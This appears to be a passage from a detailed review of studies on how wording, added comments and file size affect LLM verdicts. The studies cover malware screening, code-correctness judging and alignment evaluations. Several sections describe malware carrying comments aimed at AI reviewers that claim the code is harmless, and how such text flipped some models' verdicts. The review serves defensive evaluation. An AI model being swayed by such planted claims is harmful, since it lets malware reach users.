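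Batch calibration is risky for malware screening because it assumes that the labels are about equally common. With two labels, it amounts to subtracting the batch's average log-odds from each file's score. Suppose, with invented figures, that a batch contains 98 harmless files with scores averaging −3 and two malicious files at +3. The batch average is −2.88, so any harmless file that scored above −2.88 is now classified as malicious. If the harmless scores have a standard deviation of 1, that is about 45% of the harmless files. When Seleznyov and colleagues made one label account for 90% of the items, batch calibration's performance dropped more than any other method's and became worse than the ordinary prompt's.

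A developer can avoid this assumption by asking the same question in several layouts and taking the most common label. This majority vote also works with commercial models whose probabilities are unavailable. For GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, voting reduced the spread in 19 of 20 cases without lowering average accuracy. Each layout requires a separate model call.

### Newer models

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 were also steadier than small models before any voting. Their spreads averaged 3.2 and 4.5 points across ten tasks, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The spreads for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 still reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks.

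*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports larger effects for two commercial models from 2025, tested on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Typing and spacing errors lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. Paraphrases lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 but by 5.7 points for GPT-5. A single kind of edit changed the ranking of the models in 63% of cases.

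These figures are for the most harmful edit in each group, so a typical edit does less damage. Romanou and colleagues also ran each prompt once, so some of the variation may be run-to-run noise. Many of the errors were in the question itself, which for a code classifier is more like editing the code than rewording the instruction.

In a small project from mid-2026 on alignment evaluations, which test a model's conduct instead of its ability, researchers took seven prompts that tested honesty, persuasion and flattery, reworded them in 26 ways, and gave them to 14 models. They ran each original prompt 20 times and each reworded one four times. Noise was a central problem. In the flattery test, nearly every model's score changed more between wordings than between repeats of the same wording, but the difference was less clear in the other two tests. Most rewordings did not shift scores in a consistent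 direction, but presenting the situation as hypothetical increased flattery, especially in weaker models. Because the project used so few starting prompts, its results may not hold for other evaluations.

For the models of late 2026, the best evidence on consistency comes from Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, who tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer easily. The questions form 136 families of four. Within a family, the variants rename things, reorder clauses or change visual details, but require the same skill. Each model answered every question six times, and from those answers Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance of success under increasingly strict requirements. For the five best models, the averages are:

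| Requirement | Average |
|---|---|
| One try is correct | 96.9% |
| Four tries at the same question are all correct | 95.5% |
| Four tries at each of the family's four questions are all correct | 85.8% |

Repetition alone lowers these models' scores only slightly. Scores fall much further when a model must also answer the variants, but a drop of about that size would occur with four unrelated questions. If a model's success on each question were independent of its success on the others, its third figure would equal its second raised to the fourth power, and the third figures would average 83.3%. The actual average is only slightly higher, so a model that fails one question in a family usually answers the related ones correctly. Its failures seem to depend more on details of the question than on a missing skill.

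However, the variants may differ in more than wording. A variant can have a different correct answer from the original, and 58% of the questions include an image. Different models tend to fail on the same variant. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three questions together had only 11 wrong answers. That variant was probably just harder. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions and variants that at least one model had failed during development, so the benchmark overstates how often models fail on ordinary questions.

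Rigid scoring can't explain these failures, because a model judged each answer by its meaning, and a later audit flagged only 3% of the answers marked wrong as possibly correct. Unclear instructions are also an unlikely cause, since reviewers removed ambiguous questions and people solved most of the original questions.

Reasoning effort mattered far more here than in the economics tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra met the strictest requirement for 92.4% of families at its highest effort setting, but for only 74.3% at low effort. A company that runs its code classifier at low effort to save money should therefore test it at that setting.

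### People given the same rewordings

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tested rewordings of a labelling prompt that kept its intended meaning. Rearranging the clauses shifted the model's labels by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to the other versions. Substituting synonyms made a difference of about 3 points, which was not statistically significant. The paper draws a parallel with surveys, where researchers have long known that wording affects people's answers.

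In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) tested people and five open models with the same changes of instruction. The tasks were to rate how offensive a text was or to name the emotion in it. Ten people judged each text under each wording, and nobody saw more than one wording of the same task. Each model answered 100 times. Li and colleagues measured how much the distribution of answers under each new wording differed from that under the original, with 0 meaning no difference.

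The average difference was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for the models. The higher figure for people may reflect small samples rather than greater sensitivity, since ten answers give a much rougher picture than a hundred, and two groups of ten people would differ somewhat even with identical instructions. Comparing the effects of different edits is more informative. For people, every edit produced roughly the same difference (a standard deviation of 0.03), as one would expect if most of it came from the small groups. For models, the standard deviation was 0.14, so some edits mattered far more than others.

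People's answers also showed a statistically significant change in eight of 18 comparisons with the original wording. New sets of labels had the largest effect on people and also strongly affected the models. This is hardly a fault in either, because replacing five verbal labels with a seven-point scale requires a different kind of answer. Capital letters and a change of conjunction had no detectable effect on people. Reversing the order of the labels changed people's ratings of offensiveness, and misspelling the labels changed their answers about emotion, but Li and colleagues conclude that both edits affected the models more.

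Reasonable people disagree about offensiveness and emotion, and some of the sensitivity in models may reflect that. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), different prompts generally produced the most disagreement on texts that human coders also found hard, although the strength and direction of this relationship varied between models. For the safety classifiers described earlier, however, merely rewriting the rubric affected ambiguous and clear items about equally.

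Whether a changed verdict is a defect therefore depends on the item being judged as well as the edit. People's inconsistency in judging offensive language does not justify a model's conflicting answers to two equivalent questions about what a script does. But if the question is whether the script is malicious and nothing is known about its author, experienced reviewers might disagree too, so a verdict that changes with the wording is a reason to look for more information about the script.

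Even where people and models are equally sensitive to wording, reviewers who read an instruction differently will partly offset one another's errors. But when a company rewords the prompt of a single classifier, the new wording applies to every file, and any shift towards "benign" can affect all the borderline cases at once.

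## Malware experiments with added comments

Malware authors have a motive to add comments that make a reviewer less suspicious. Two experiments, in 2023 and 2026, tested how such comments affect a model's verdict on malicious code.

### GPT-3.5 and newly published packages

Programmers download packages of code from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript), where attackers also publish malicious packages. In April 2023, Plate described a trial at the security company Endor Labs that monitored both registries. For each newly published artifact (a downloadable file; a package may have several), the company's software collected code snippets with warning signs, such as suspicious text or risky combinations of functions. It then asked GPT-3.5 whether each snippet was malicious, stopping at the first one the model flagged.

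Over several days, the model flagged 34 of 1,874 artifacts. Plate reviewed these and found that 13 contained malware and 15 were clear false positives. Five others contained obfuscated code, which is deliberately made hard to read, but Plate found nothing malicious in them. The last was a harmless demonstration that a package can download and open an image during installation. If only malware counts, 38% of the flags were correct. Plate also counts the obfuscated artifacts and the demonstration as fair warnings, which raises the figure to 19 of 34, or 56%. Malware from five packages was still available for download, and the registries removed it within hours of Plate's report.

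Most of the false positives came from snippets cut off by the limit on prompt length. In one case, GPT-3.5 output a warning that the code stopped in the middle of a function and should not be run until someone had checked the rest.

The trial can't give a detection rate, because Plate only spot-checked the 1,840 artifacts that the model had passed. One of them contained the script that GPT-3.5 had described accurately but called not malicious. The script compressed files from the gaming platform Steam, including ones used to authenticate a user, and sent them to an address that it had fetched in encoded form from a web page. The hidden address and the choice of files were strong evidence of malicious intent, and the model had mentioned both.

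GPT-3.5 made a similar judgement about a tool for penetration testing (attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses). The model described how the code took commands from a remote server and could give an outsider control of the machine, but called it benign because no single action seemed malicious. GPT-4 disagreed, and Plate sided with GPT-4. Plate doesn't attribute either mistake to a misleading comment.

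Plate also tried to mislead GPT-3.5. Innocent function names, comments suggesting a harmless purpose, and added text strings could each change the verdict from malicious to benign. In one example, the model accepted the comment and described the code as apparently benign because it "only downloads additional code and executes it". Plate found no easy way to word the instructions so that the model would ignore comments and names.

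These examples show that such flips happened, but Plate doesn't report how many scripts were involved or how often the verdict changed. The model ran at its default temperature, so some of its answers would have varied even without the added comments. Plate also doesn't report a comparison with neutral comments.

Two months later, Plate (2023), in *Reviewing Malware with LLMs*, replaced the yes-or-no question with a risk score from 0 to 9 and removed comments before submitting the code. On one snippet written for this test, removing the comments raised GPT-3.5's score from 4 to 5. That shift is small compared with the differences between models. When GPT-3.5 and Google's text-bison scored the same code, their scores differed by one point in 514 of 1,098 cases and by more in 96. For a package whose undisguised code sent the user's name and computer name to an outside server, GPT-3.5 gave a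 score of 2, text-bison 5 and GPT-4 8.

### Seven models and 100 malicious scripts

The second experiment began with a real script. Cloudflare runs customers' small programs, called Workers, on its network and screens them for abuse. In March 2026, its researchers found a Worker with thousands of lines of repeated comments, in several languages, telling AI reviewers that the code was harmless (Cloudflare, 2026). Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, and the security company ESET report other malware found in 2026 that also carried text aimed at AI analysers. The presence of such text does not show that it worked, and the best techniques Fetterman describes succeeded in only about 35% of test runs.

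Cloudflare first tested comments of this kind on short excerpts of about 2,000 tokens, where they made most of the cheaper models more likely to flag the code. The larger experiment used whole scripts, or as much of them as each model could accept. Cloudflare chose 100 Workers it had confirmed as malicious or abusive: 52 for phishing, 35 for proxies and tunnels, 7 for file hosting and 6 for streaming abuse. The researchers made 23 versions of each, with up to 1,000 reassuring comments in one of five languages, and sent 18,400 requests to the models.

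Cloudflare does not name the seven models. It calls three "frontier", meaning flagship systems, and four "non-frontier", meaning faster and cheaper ones. The table shows the share of the malicious scripts each model flagged.

| Model | No added comments | 20 comments | 1,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% |
| Frontier 2 | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Frontier 3 | 62% | 67% | 75% |
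| Non-frontier 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% |
| Non-frontier 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| Non-frontier 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
| Non-frontier 4 | 59% | 65% | 72% |

With 20 comments, detection fell by 23 percentage points in Non-frontier 1 and by 5 in Non-frontier 3. It stayed the same in Frontier 1 and rose in the other four. The average over the seven models barely changed, from 68.0% to 67.4%.

Some of the smaller changes may be chance, since Cloudflare reports no repeated runs of the same input. If run-to-run noise flipped 20 of a model's 100 verdicts, with each flip equally likely to go either way, the net change would be at most about 9 points in either direction 95% of the time. The rises of 3, 5 and 6 points could then easily be chance and the rise of 10 would be borderline, but the fall of 23 would be far too large to be chance, so the comments almost certainly affected Non-frontier 1.

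Frontier 1 flagged 67% of the scripts both with and without 20 added comments, but not necessarily the same scripts each time. Every added comment contained a safety claim, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the claim from the effect of having more comments.

### File size behind the headline result

Cloudflare's headline finding is about the share of the file that the comments make up. When it was below 1%, average detection was 53.3%, compared with 67.3% for the unedited scripts. Cloudflare concludes that reassuring comments work best when they are a tiny part of a file. The full figures, for comments in English, are:

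| Comments as a share of the file | Valid answers | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 789 | 67.3% |
| Under 1% | 2,528 | 53.3% |
| 1–10% | 822 | 77.0% |
| 25–50% | 283 | 97.9% |
| Over 50% | 439 | 98.9% |

The rows, however, compare different scripts. Suppose each comment is 500 bytes long, an invented figure. One comment is less than 1% of any script above about 50 KB, but 20 comments are less than 1% only in scripts above about 1 MB. Many versions of a large script therefore fall into the lowest group, while small scripts move into the higher groups after only a few comments. If models often miss malicious code in large files, detection in the lowest group will be poor even if the comments have no effect.

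Cloudflare's figures by file size show that models do miss malware. The last row below is a recalculation that weights each file size by its number of scripts.

| File size | Scripts | No added comments | One comment | 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
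| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |
| All sizes, weighted | 100 | 66.8% | 65.1% | 66.9% |

For the same 100 scripts, adding one comment lowered detection by less than 2 points and adding 20 left it unchanged, far from the headline drop of 14 points. Detection differed much more between small and large files. Without any added comments, the models caught at least 94% of malicious scripts under 500 KB and 17.6% of those over 3 MB.

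By a rough calculation, the mix of files could account for about 12 of the 14 points of the drop, and the comments for about 2. Without comments, average detection was 91% for scripts under 3 MB. If it stayed at 91% after the edits and detection in larger scripts fell to 13%, the lowest group would average 53.3%, provided that 48% of its answers concerned scripts over 3 MB, compared with 33% in the whole collection. The same mix of scripts would have averaged about 55.6% without comments.

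File size also accounts for most of the high detection rate among scripts in which comments exceed a quarter of the file. The models caught 98% to 99% of these scripts, so Cloudflare describes that proportion of comments as a giveaway. But these must mostly be small scripts, and the models caught about 96% of scripts under 500 KB without added comments.

The recalculation covers only scripts with one or 20 added comments, and it assumes that every script received the same number of usable answers. Cloudflare has not published results for each script, so the actual mix of sizes in the lowest group is unknown, and the table by comment share has no row for 10–25%. The number of models is also unclear. Seven models judging 100 unedited scripts once would give only 700 answers, but there are 789 valid answers for these scripts. The total of 18,400 requests equals 100 scripts times 23 versions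 times eight. An eighth model missing from the published table would explain both figures, but Cloudflare doesn't mention one.

The recalculation doesn't show that comments are harmless either. With 20 comments, detection in scripts over 3 MB fell by about 5 points, a loss of nearly a third of the few correct verdicts there. The average also hides the change in one model, Non-frontier 1. It missed 33 scripts with 20 comments. All the models together made only about three misses on scripts under 500 KB, so at least 30 of its misses must have been among the 46 larger scripts. Before the edit, it had missed only ten scripts of any size. If it gave a usable answer for nearly every script, its detections among the larger scripts fell from at least 36 of 46 to at most about 16.

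This is a large effect, but its cause is uncertain. Non-frontier 1 could accept only 376 KB of text, the least of any model, so it never received any of those 46 scripts in full. It may have flagged many of them because the text it received included the malicious part. Or it may have treated incomplete code as suspicious, as GPT-3.5 did in 2023, and the comments may have counteracted this. In the second case, its original 90% would overstate its ability to find malicious code.

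### Why models miss malware in large files

A model can miss malicious code because it never receives that part of the file or because it overlooks the code among a lot of harmless code. Cloudflare suggests that both happened. Many of its large scripts included whole software libraries, and it reports that models missed code that sent data out through Telegram when thousands of lines of library code surrounded it. But no model could accept more than 2.8 MB of text, so every script over 3 MB had to be shortened for every model. The 17.6% detection rate therefore doesn't measure how often models overlooked code they had received.

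*CASHEWS* (2026) provides independent evidence on size and includes harmless files. Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, who work at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Socket, a company that scans packages for malware, collected 4,884 JavaScript files from npm packages, half of them malicious. They asked GPT-5 nano, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash to rate how malicious each file was. If a file was too long for a detector to analyse, they counted it as passed. The table shows results for single prompts on all files and on the 512 files longer than 25,000 tokens (roughly 100 KB).

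| Model | Malware missed, all files | Malware missed, large files | Harmless files flagged, large files |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7.2% | 36.7% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.3% | 34.9% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 11.5% | 34.3% | 0.0% |

These rates imply that large files, which were only 7% of the malware, made up 20% to 35% of the malware that the models missed. GPT-5 nano was worse at telling malicious from harmless files when the files were large. A general tendency to flag fewer large files can't explain its result, because its false positive rate was higher for large files (1.2%) than for all files (0.5%).

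Much of that loss came from files that the models never read, because about 30% of the large files were too long for the single-prompt detectors. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues used a preparation tool to shorten the code and submitted selected parts of any file that was still too long, so the detectors could examine at least part of every file. With these changes, the share of malware missed in large files fell to between 15.7% and 21.1%. The tool also made the code easier to interpret, so the improvement wasn't due only to coverage. Some malware was still missed because the malicious part wasn't selected.

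In a real attack in June 2026, hackers compromised an npm package with more than 100,000 weekly downloads and put their code in a 4.5 MB file, encoded as a list of more than 1.3 million numbers. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues note that detectors often skip files of this size.

### Higher detection without harmless scripts

In Cloudflare's experiment, five of the seven models caught more malicious scripts with 1,000 comments than with none, and Non-frontier 2's detection rate rose from 65% to 91%. Since only 67 of the scripts were under 3 MB, Non-frontier 2 must have flagged at least 24 of the 33 larger ones. The comments probably didn't help it find malicious code in those files. Cloudflare's explanation is that the model treated the repeated safety claims themselves as a sign of fraud.

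That suspicion may be reasonable, because honest programmers rarely write hundreds of assurances to AI reviewers. But Cloudflare tested no harmless scripts, so we can't tell from its results whether the models got better at distinguishing malicious code from harmless code or merely changed their threshold for flagging code. Cloudflare warns that a classifier could wrongly flag legitimate AI applications because of overzealous documentation or instructions.

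The signal detection formulas give a rough estimate of how much the comments might raise the false alarm rate. If the comments only shifted Non-frontier 2's threshold, the rise from 65% to 91% would correspond to an increase of 0.96 in both *z*(*H*) and *z*(*F*). A false alarm rate of 2% would then become about 14%. The actual figure could be higher or lower, and the model's discrimination may also have changed.

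With 1,000 comments, Frontier 1 and Frontier 3 sometimes returned garbled text or refused to answer. Cloudflare excluded malformed answers from the table of results by comment share, but in practice such an answer can let a malicious script through.

Another experiment shows that a high detection rate can be misleading. In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 103 files, ten of them malicious, using five styles of prompt and up to three temperature settings. The models caught at least half of the malicious files in all but 1.6% of the configurations, but in 51% of the configurations, most of the files they flagged were harmless.

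Ryan and colleagues found that adding solved examples to a prompt that otherwise contained only instructions lowered the average F1 score across configurations from 0.74 to 0.23. F1 combines the share of malicious files caught with the share of flags that are correct, and its maximum is 1. With the examples, 11 of the 13 models scored about as low as a model that flagged every file. Such a model would get a perfect score on a test containing only malicious files. In other classification tasks, by contrast, solved examples usually made results better and more stable.

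The sample was small, so each missed malicious file lowered the detection rate by 10 percentage points. Most of the models were small too, and GPT-4.1, the only commercial one, had a perfect score with the examples. Newer models can flag harmless code less often, as the low false positive rates in Noirot Ferrand and colleagues' study show. But that study did not add reassuring comments, so we can't tell from it how those models would treat a harmless file full of them.

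### The language of the comments

Cloudflare also compared comments in English, Estonian, Chinese, Russian and Arabic. The table shows detection with 1,000 comments in each language.

| Model | English | Estonian | Chinese | Russian | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier 1 | 76% | 83% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Frontier 2 | 68% | 65% | 69% | 69% | 67% |
| Frontier 3 | 75% | 72% | 79% | 75% | 79% |
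| Non-frontier 1 | 72% | 69% | 74% | 78% | 68% |
| Non-frontier 2 | 91% | 85% | 89% | 86% | 84% |
| Non-frontier 3 | 68% | 73% | 69% | 82% | 79% |
| Non-frontier 4 | 72% | 66% | 71% | 75% | 68% |

Non-frontier 3 showed the largest difference. Its flag rate was 14 percentage points higher for scripts with Russian comments than for those with English ones. According to Cloudflare, this model described the Russian comments as signs of social engineering, which means manipulating people into helping an attacker. Frontier 1 flagged 83% of the scripts in each of the other four languages and 76% in English, so it may have reacted to any language other than English. Non-frontier 2, by contrast, flagged the most scripts when the comments were in English.

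Averaged over the seven models, detection ranged only from 73% to 78% across the five languages. Cloudflare interprets the differences as stereotypes about languages, but some of its specific claims are stronger than these figures support. For example, it reports a distinct bias against Chinese and Arabic in Frontier 2. With 1,000 comments, that model flagged 69% of the scripts with Chinese comments and 67% of those with Arabic comments, compared with 68% for English. Cloudflare also tested languages at other comment levels, but it published percentages only for this one. Without repeated runs, differences of a few points may be due to chance.

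If the 14-point difference for Russian is real, it could mean more false alarms for the many programmers who write ordinary comments in Russian, because a classifier might treat the language itself as suspicious. Cloudflare's results can't show whether this happens, because every comment in the experiment contained a safety claim and every script was malicious or abusive.

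## Comments, names and unused code in judging correctness

Researchers studying judgments of code correctness can distinguish a threshold shift from a loss of discrimination, because they can easily collect correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem and edit both in the same way. Cloudflare could not make this distinction because its test set contained only malicious code.

### Six edits to correct and incorrect programs

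Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, edited programs in C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For each language, they chose 200 problems from a beginners' programming contest, with one correct and one incorrect human solution to each. The incorrect programs ran but gave wrong answers. The researchers removed all existing comments from the 2,000 programs, then made six edited versions of each. Four versions had an added comment, which declared the code correct, credited it to an expert, credited it to a beginner, or misdescribed what it did. The fifth replaced the variable names with random strings of 24 letters, and the sixth added a function that the program never called.

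Six models, mostly from 2024 and all much less capable than current ones, read the task description and the code, wrote out their reasoning and answered "correct" or "incorrect". The description specifies what the program should do, so none of the six edits should affect the answer.

The table shows GPT-4o's results for C++. *H* is the share of correct programs that the judge accepts, and *F* is the share of incorrect programs that it accepts. Discrimination (*d*′) and threshold (*c*), introduced earlier, are calculated from *H* and *F*. A negative *c* means the judge leans towards accepting.

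| Version | Correct code accepted | Incorrect code accepted | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.5% | 41.6% | 1.47 | −0.52 |
| Comment declares code correct | 94.8% | 51.0% | 1.60 | −0.83 |
| Comment credits an expert | 91.0% | 42.4% | 1.53 | −0.57 |
| Comment credits a beginner | 85.3% | 35.8% | 1.41 | −0.34 |
| Comment misdescribes the task | 67.1% | 25.5% | 1.10 | +0.11 |
| Random variable names | 89.1% | 47.2% | 1.30 | −0.58 |
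| One unused function | 86.5% | 40.8% | 1.34 | −0.44 |

When a comment declared the code correct, GPT-4o accepted more of both the correct and the incorrect programs. It became more lenient but no worse at telling them apart. Its *d*′, which measures that ability, rose from 1.47 to 1.60, but the rise may be chance, since with 200 programs of each kind the standard error of each value is about 0.15. The comment had the same effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose *d*′ was 1.21 without it and 1.25 with it.

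The misdescribed task had a different effect. GPT-4o accepted far fewer programs, and its *d*′ fell to 1.10.

Accuracy alone would hide this difference. GPT-4o judged 74% of the original C++ programs correctly, 72% of those declared correct and 71% of those with a misdescribed task. The last figure would have been lower if GPT-4o had not been too lenient on the original programs, because becoming stricter corrected some of its wrong acceptances. When a comment declared the code correct, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate rose by about 16 percentage points for both correct and incorrect programs. At least 16% of its verdicts must therefore have changed, but its accuracy only went from 72.3% to 72.7%.

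In tests by Moon and colleagues, comments crediting the code to an expert and comments crediting it to a beginner generally moved GPT-4o's judgments in opposite directions. The presence of a comment alone cannot explain this difference, although the tests did not include a neutral comment.

### Results for all six models

The next table gives *d*′ for each model, calculated from the published figures and averaged over the five languages.

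| Model | Original | Declared correct | Task misdescribed | Random names | Unused function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.35 | 1.43 | 1.04 | 1.22 | 1.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.11 | 1.02 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.23 | 1.31 | 1.03 | 1.18 | 1.30 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.24 | 1.25 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.25 |

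A comment declaring the code correct changed average *d*′ by about 0.1 or less in every model, and not always in the same direction. The change was this small even for Llama 3.1 70B, which accepted 55% of the correct C++ programs without the comment and 81% with it. Misdescribing the task lowered *d*′ by 0.2 to 0.3 in all six models.

One explanation is that a claim of correctness is the same for every program, so it shifts all the scores by a similar amount. A false description varies by program and may fit some code better than other code, which would reorder the scores. The judges' written reasoning offers some support for this. In one published example, a judge repeated the false description and used it to justify rejecting a correct program. In another, faulty code had a comment claiming it was correct, and the judge reasoned soundly but still answered "correct".

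Moon and colleagues conclude that larger models are no more robust than smaller ones, and may be less so. Misdescribing the task changed GPT-4o's accuracy figures by an average of 20.8 points and Llama 3.1 8B's by 11.7. But Llama 3.1 8B accepted only 12% to 28% of correct programs before the edit, so its acceptance rate had little room to fall. Measured by *c*, its threshold for C++ moved by 0.93, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4o. This suggests that Llama 3.1 8B was at least as sensitive, although estimates from such low acceptance rates are rough.

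### Random names and unused functions

Random variable names made the judges more lenient in 80% of the comparisons. Moon and colleagues suggest that models may treat long, unfamiliar names as a sign of sophistication. In a further test, random one-letter names made Gemini 2.0 Flash slightly stricter, but names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and the leniency increased with length.

Alternatively, meaningless names may make mistakes harder to find, and a judge that finds no mistake accepts the program. GPT-4o's C++ results fit this explanation better. With random names, it accepted about as many correct programs as before but 5.6 percentage points more of the incorrect ones. Average *d*′ also fell for all six models, though by only 0.02 to 0.18. Both explanations could be partly right, since a judge can become more lenient and also miss more mistakes.

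A single unused function had no consistent effect on leniency. With more of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted more Python programs of both kinds:

| Unused functions | Correct code accepted | Incorrect code accepted | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.7% | 36.5% | 1.18 |
| 1 | 81.6% | 43.2% | 1.07 |
| 2 | 82.8% | 39.7% | 1.21 |
| 4 | 85.0% | 50.3% | 1.03 |
| 6 | 88.2% | 55.1% | 1.06 |
| 8 | 89.3% | 53.4% | 1.16 |

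With eight unused functions, the judge accepted more than half of the incorrect programs, but its *d*′ was almost the same as at the start, so this is again mostly a threshold shift. The programs had also become five to six times as long, so the cause may be length rather than the unused functions themselves. Unlike the largest files in the malware experiments, these contest programs were short enough for the judge to read in full.

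### Writing test cases before judging

Moon and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to write at least three test cases from the task description, then judge the Python programs by working through those cases. The model had to predict each program's output without running it.

Test cases protected the judge from some edits but not others. A misdescribed task lowered the share of correct programs accepted by 10.8 points without test cases and by 3.3 points with them. A comment declaring the code correct still raised acceptance of correct programs by 8.1 points, compared with 8.4 without test cases, and acceptance of incorrect programs by 6.7 points, compared with 11.7. This may be because test cases remind the judge what the task is, which helps against a false description but gives little indication of whether the code passes.

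The method also made the judge worse on unedited programs. Its accuracy fell from 71.6% to 66.8%, and its *d*′ from 1.18 to 0.87. It accepted 63.8% of the correct programs, down from 79.7%, possibly because it wrote wrong expected outputs or made mistakes in tracing the code.

### Judges that choose between two programs

In *Bias in the Loop* (April 2026), Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard audited judges that compare two answers, only one of which is correct. They used 5,352 pairs covering code generation, code repair and unit-test writing. They left the code unchanged but added a note to the prompt that gave the first answer an irrelevant distinction, such as being a revised version or having a confident tone. For two small open models, they ran each pair in both orders.

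Reversing the order serves the same purpose as including both correct and incorrect programs. If a note only makes the judge favour the first answer, accuracy will rise when that answer is right and fall when it is wrong. The results for code generation were:

| Judge | Note about the first answer | Accuracy, correct answer first | Accuracy, correct answer second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
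| Qwen3-4B | None | 67.5% | 75.4% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Revised version | 76.7% | 65.5% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | Longer answer | 57.6% | 80.2% | 68.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | None | 61.0% | 44.3% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Revised version | 86.9% | 16.8% | 51.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Longer answer | 30.4% | 72.1% | 51.2% |

The notes changed accuracy a lot in each order but had little effect on the average. Qwen3-4B kept most of its ability to pick the correct answer. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B had almost no such ability to begin with, since its average was close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the notes largely determined which answer it guessed.

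A judge can also become more consistent between runs by relying on an irrelevant cue. Without a note, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B gave the same verdict twice on only 58.6% of the code generation pairs. When the note called the first answer a revised version, it did so on 77.4%, but its accuracy did not improve.

The figures for Qwen3-4B need caution because it gave a usable verdict only 44% of the time, and accuracy covers only those cases. The audit also reports results for an unspecified GPT model, but these should not count as separate evidence. The GPT model's overall accuracy is higher than Qwen3-4B's by exactly the same amount for every note: 12.48 points on code generation, 8.50 on code repair and 19.03 on unit tests. Two models tested independently would not differ by the same amount every time. Zhao and colleagues do not explain the pattern.

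### Misleading text when predicting a program's output

When a model is asked what a function returns for a given input, leniency cannot affect its answer, because it is not judging whether the code is correct. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models from 2024 and early 2025 on 1,279 such questions, which they had to answer without writing out their reasoning. The questions came from CRUXEval, a set of short functions written by a model, and LiveCodeBench, which uses human solutions to contest problems. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

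| Edit | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Names replaced with placeholders | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| Conditions rewritten | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Unused code added | 8.0 | 3.9 |
| All three of these together | 13.2 | 15.5 |
| Misleading comments | 12.0 | 16.0 |
| Misleading printed messages | 12.3 | 15.0 |
| Misleading hints about the output | 7.1 | 17.8 |

Misleading comments reduced accuracy about as much as all three changes to the code combined. Printed messages with misleading text had a similar effect, so the problem was not limited to comments. Placeholder names had a larger effect in LiveCodeBench, where functions had meaningful names, than in CRUXEval, where most functions are called `f`.

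Averaging results over different kinds of misleading text can hide large differences between models. On LiveCodeBench, misleading comments lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by 7 points and false hints about the output lowered it by 32. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the losses were 34 and 13 points. A test that used only one kind would rank the two models' robustness in the wrong order for the other.

Lam and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduced the losses but did not remove them. Three models trained to reason at length, including OpenAI's o3-mini, handled most edits better. They used two to three times as many tokens to resolve the contradictions, and one of them, QwQ-32B, sometimes got stuck re-examining a false hint.

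### Doubts about the effect of restructured code

Renaming variables sometimes appears to improve output prediction. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, tested nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on the same two sets of programs. On LiveCodeBench, random variable names raised Qwen2.5-Coder's accuracy from 62.6% to 76.6% and GPT-5.2's from 97.1% to 98.5%, but lowered Gemini 3's from 100% to 68.1%. Changes to loops seemed to hurt every model. When they moved the last one or two iterations of a loop outside it, without changing the result, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 29.0% and Gemini 3's to 29.6%.

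These drops are probably too large to be real. After the loop change, every model kept between 24% and 33% of its original accuracy on LiveCodeBench, whether it had started at 33% or 100%. This would happen if only about 30% of the programs had a suitable loop and all the others counted as failures. The drops from simpler edits also look too large. Reversing the two sides of a comparison, such as writing `0 == n` for `n == 0`, apparently lowered GPT-5.2's score on CRUXEval by 38 points. In Lam and colleagues' experiment, more complicated rewriting of conditions lowered the scores of much weaker models by an average of 1.5 points on the same functions.

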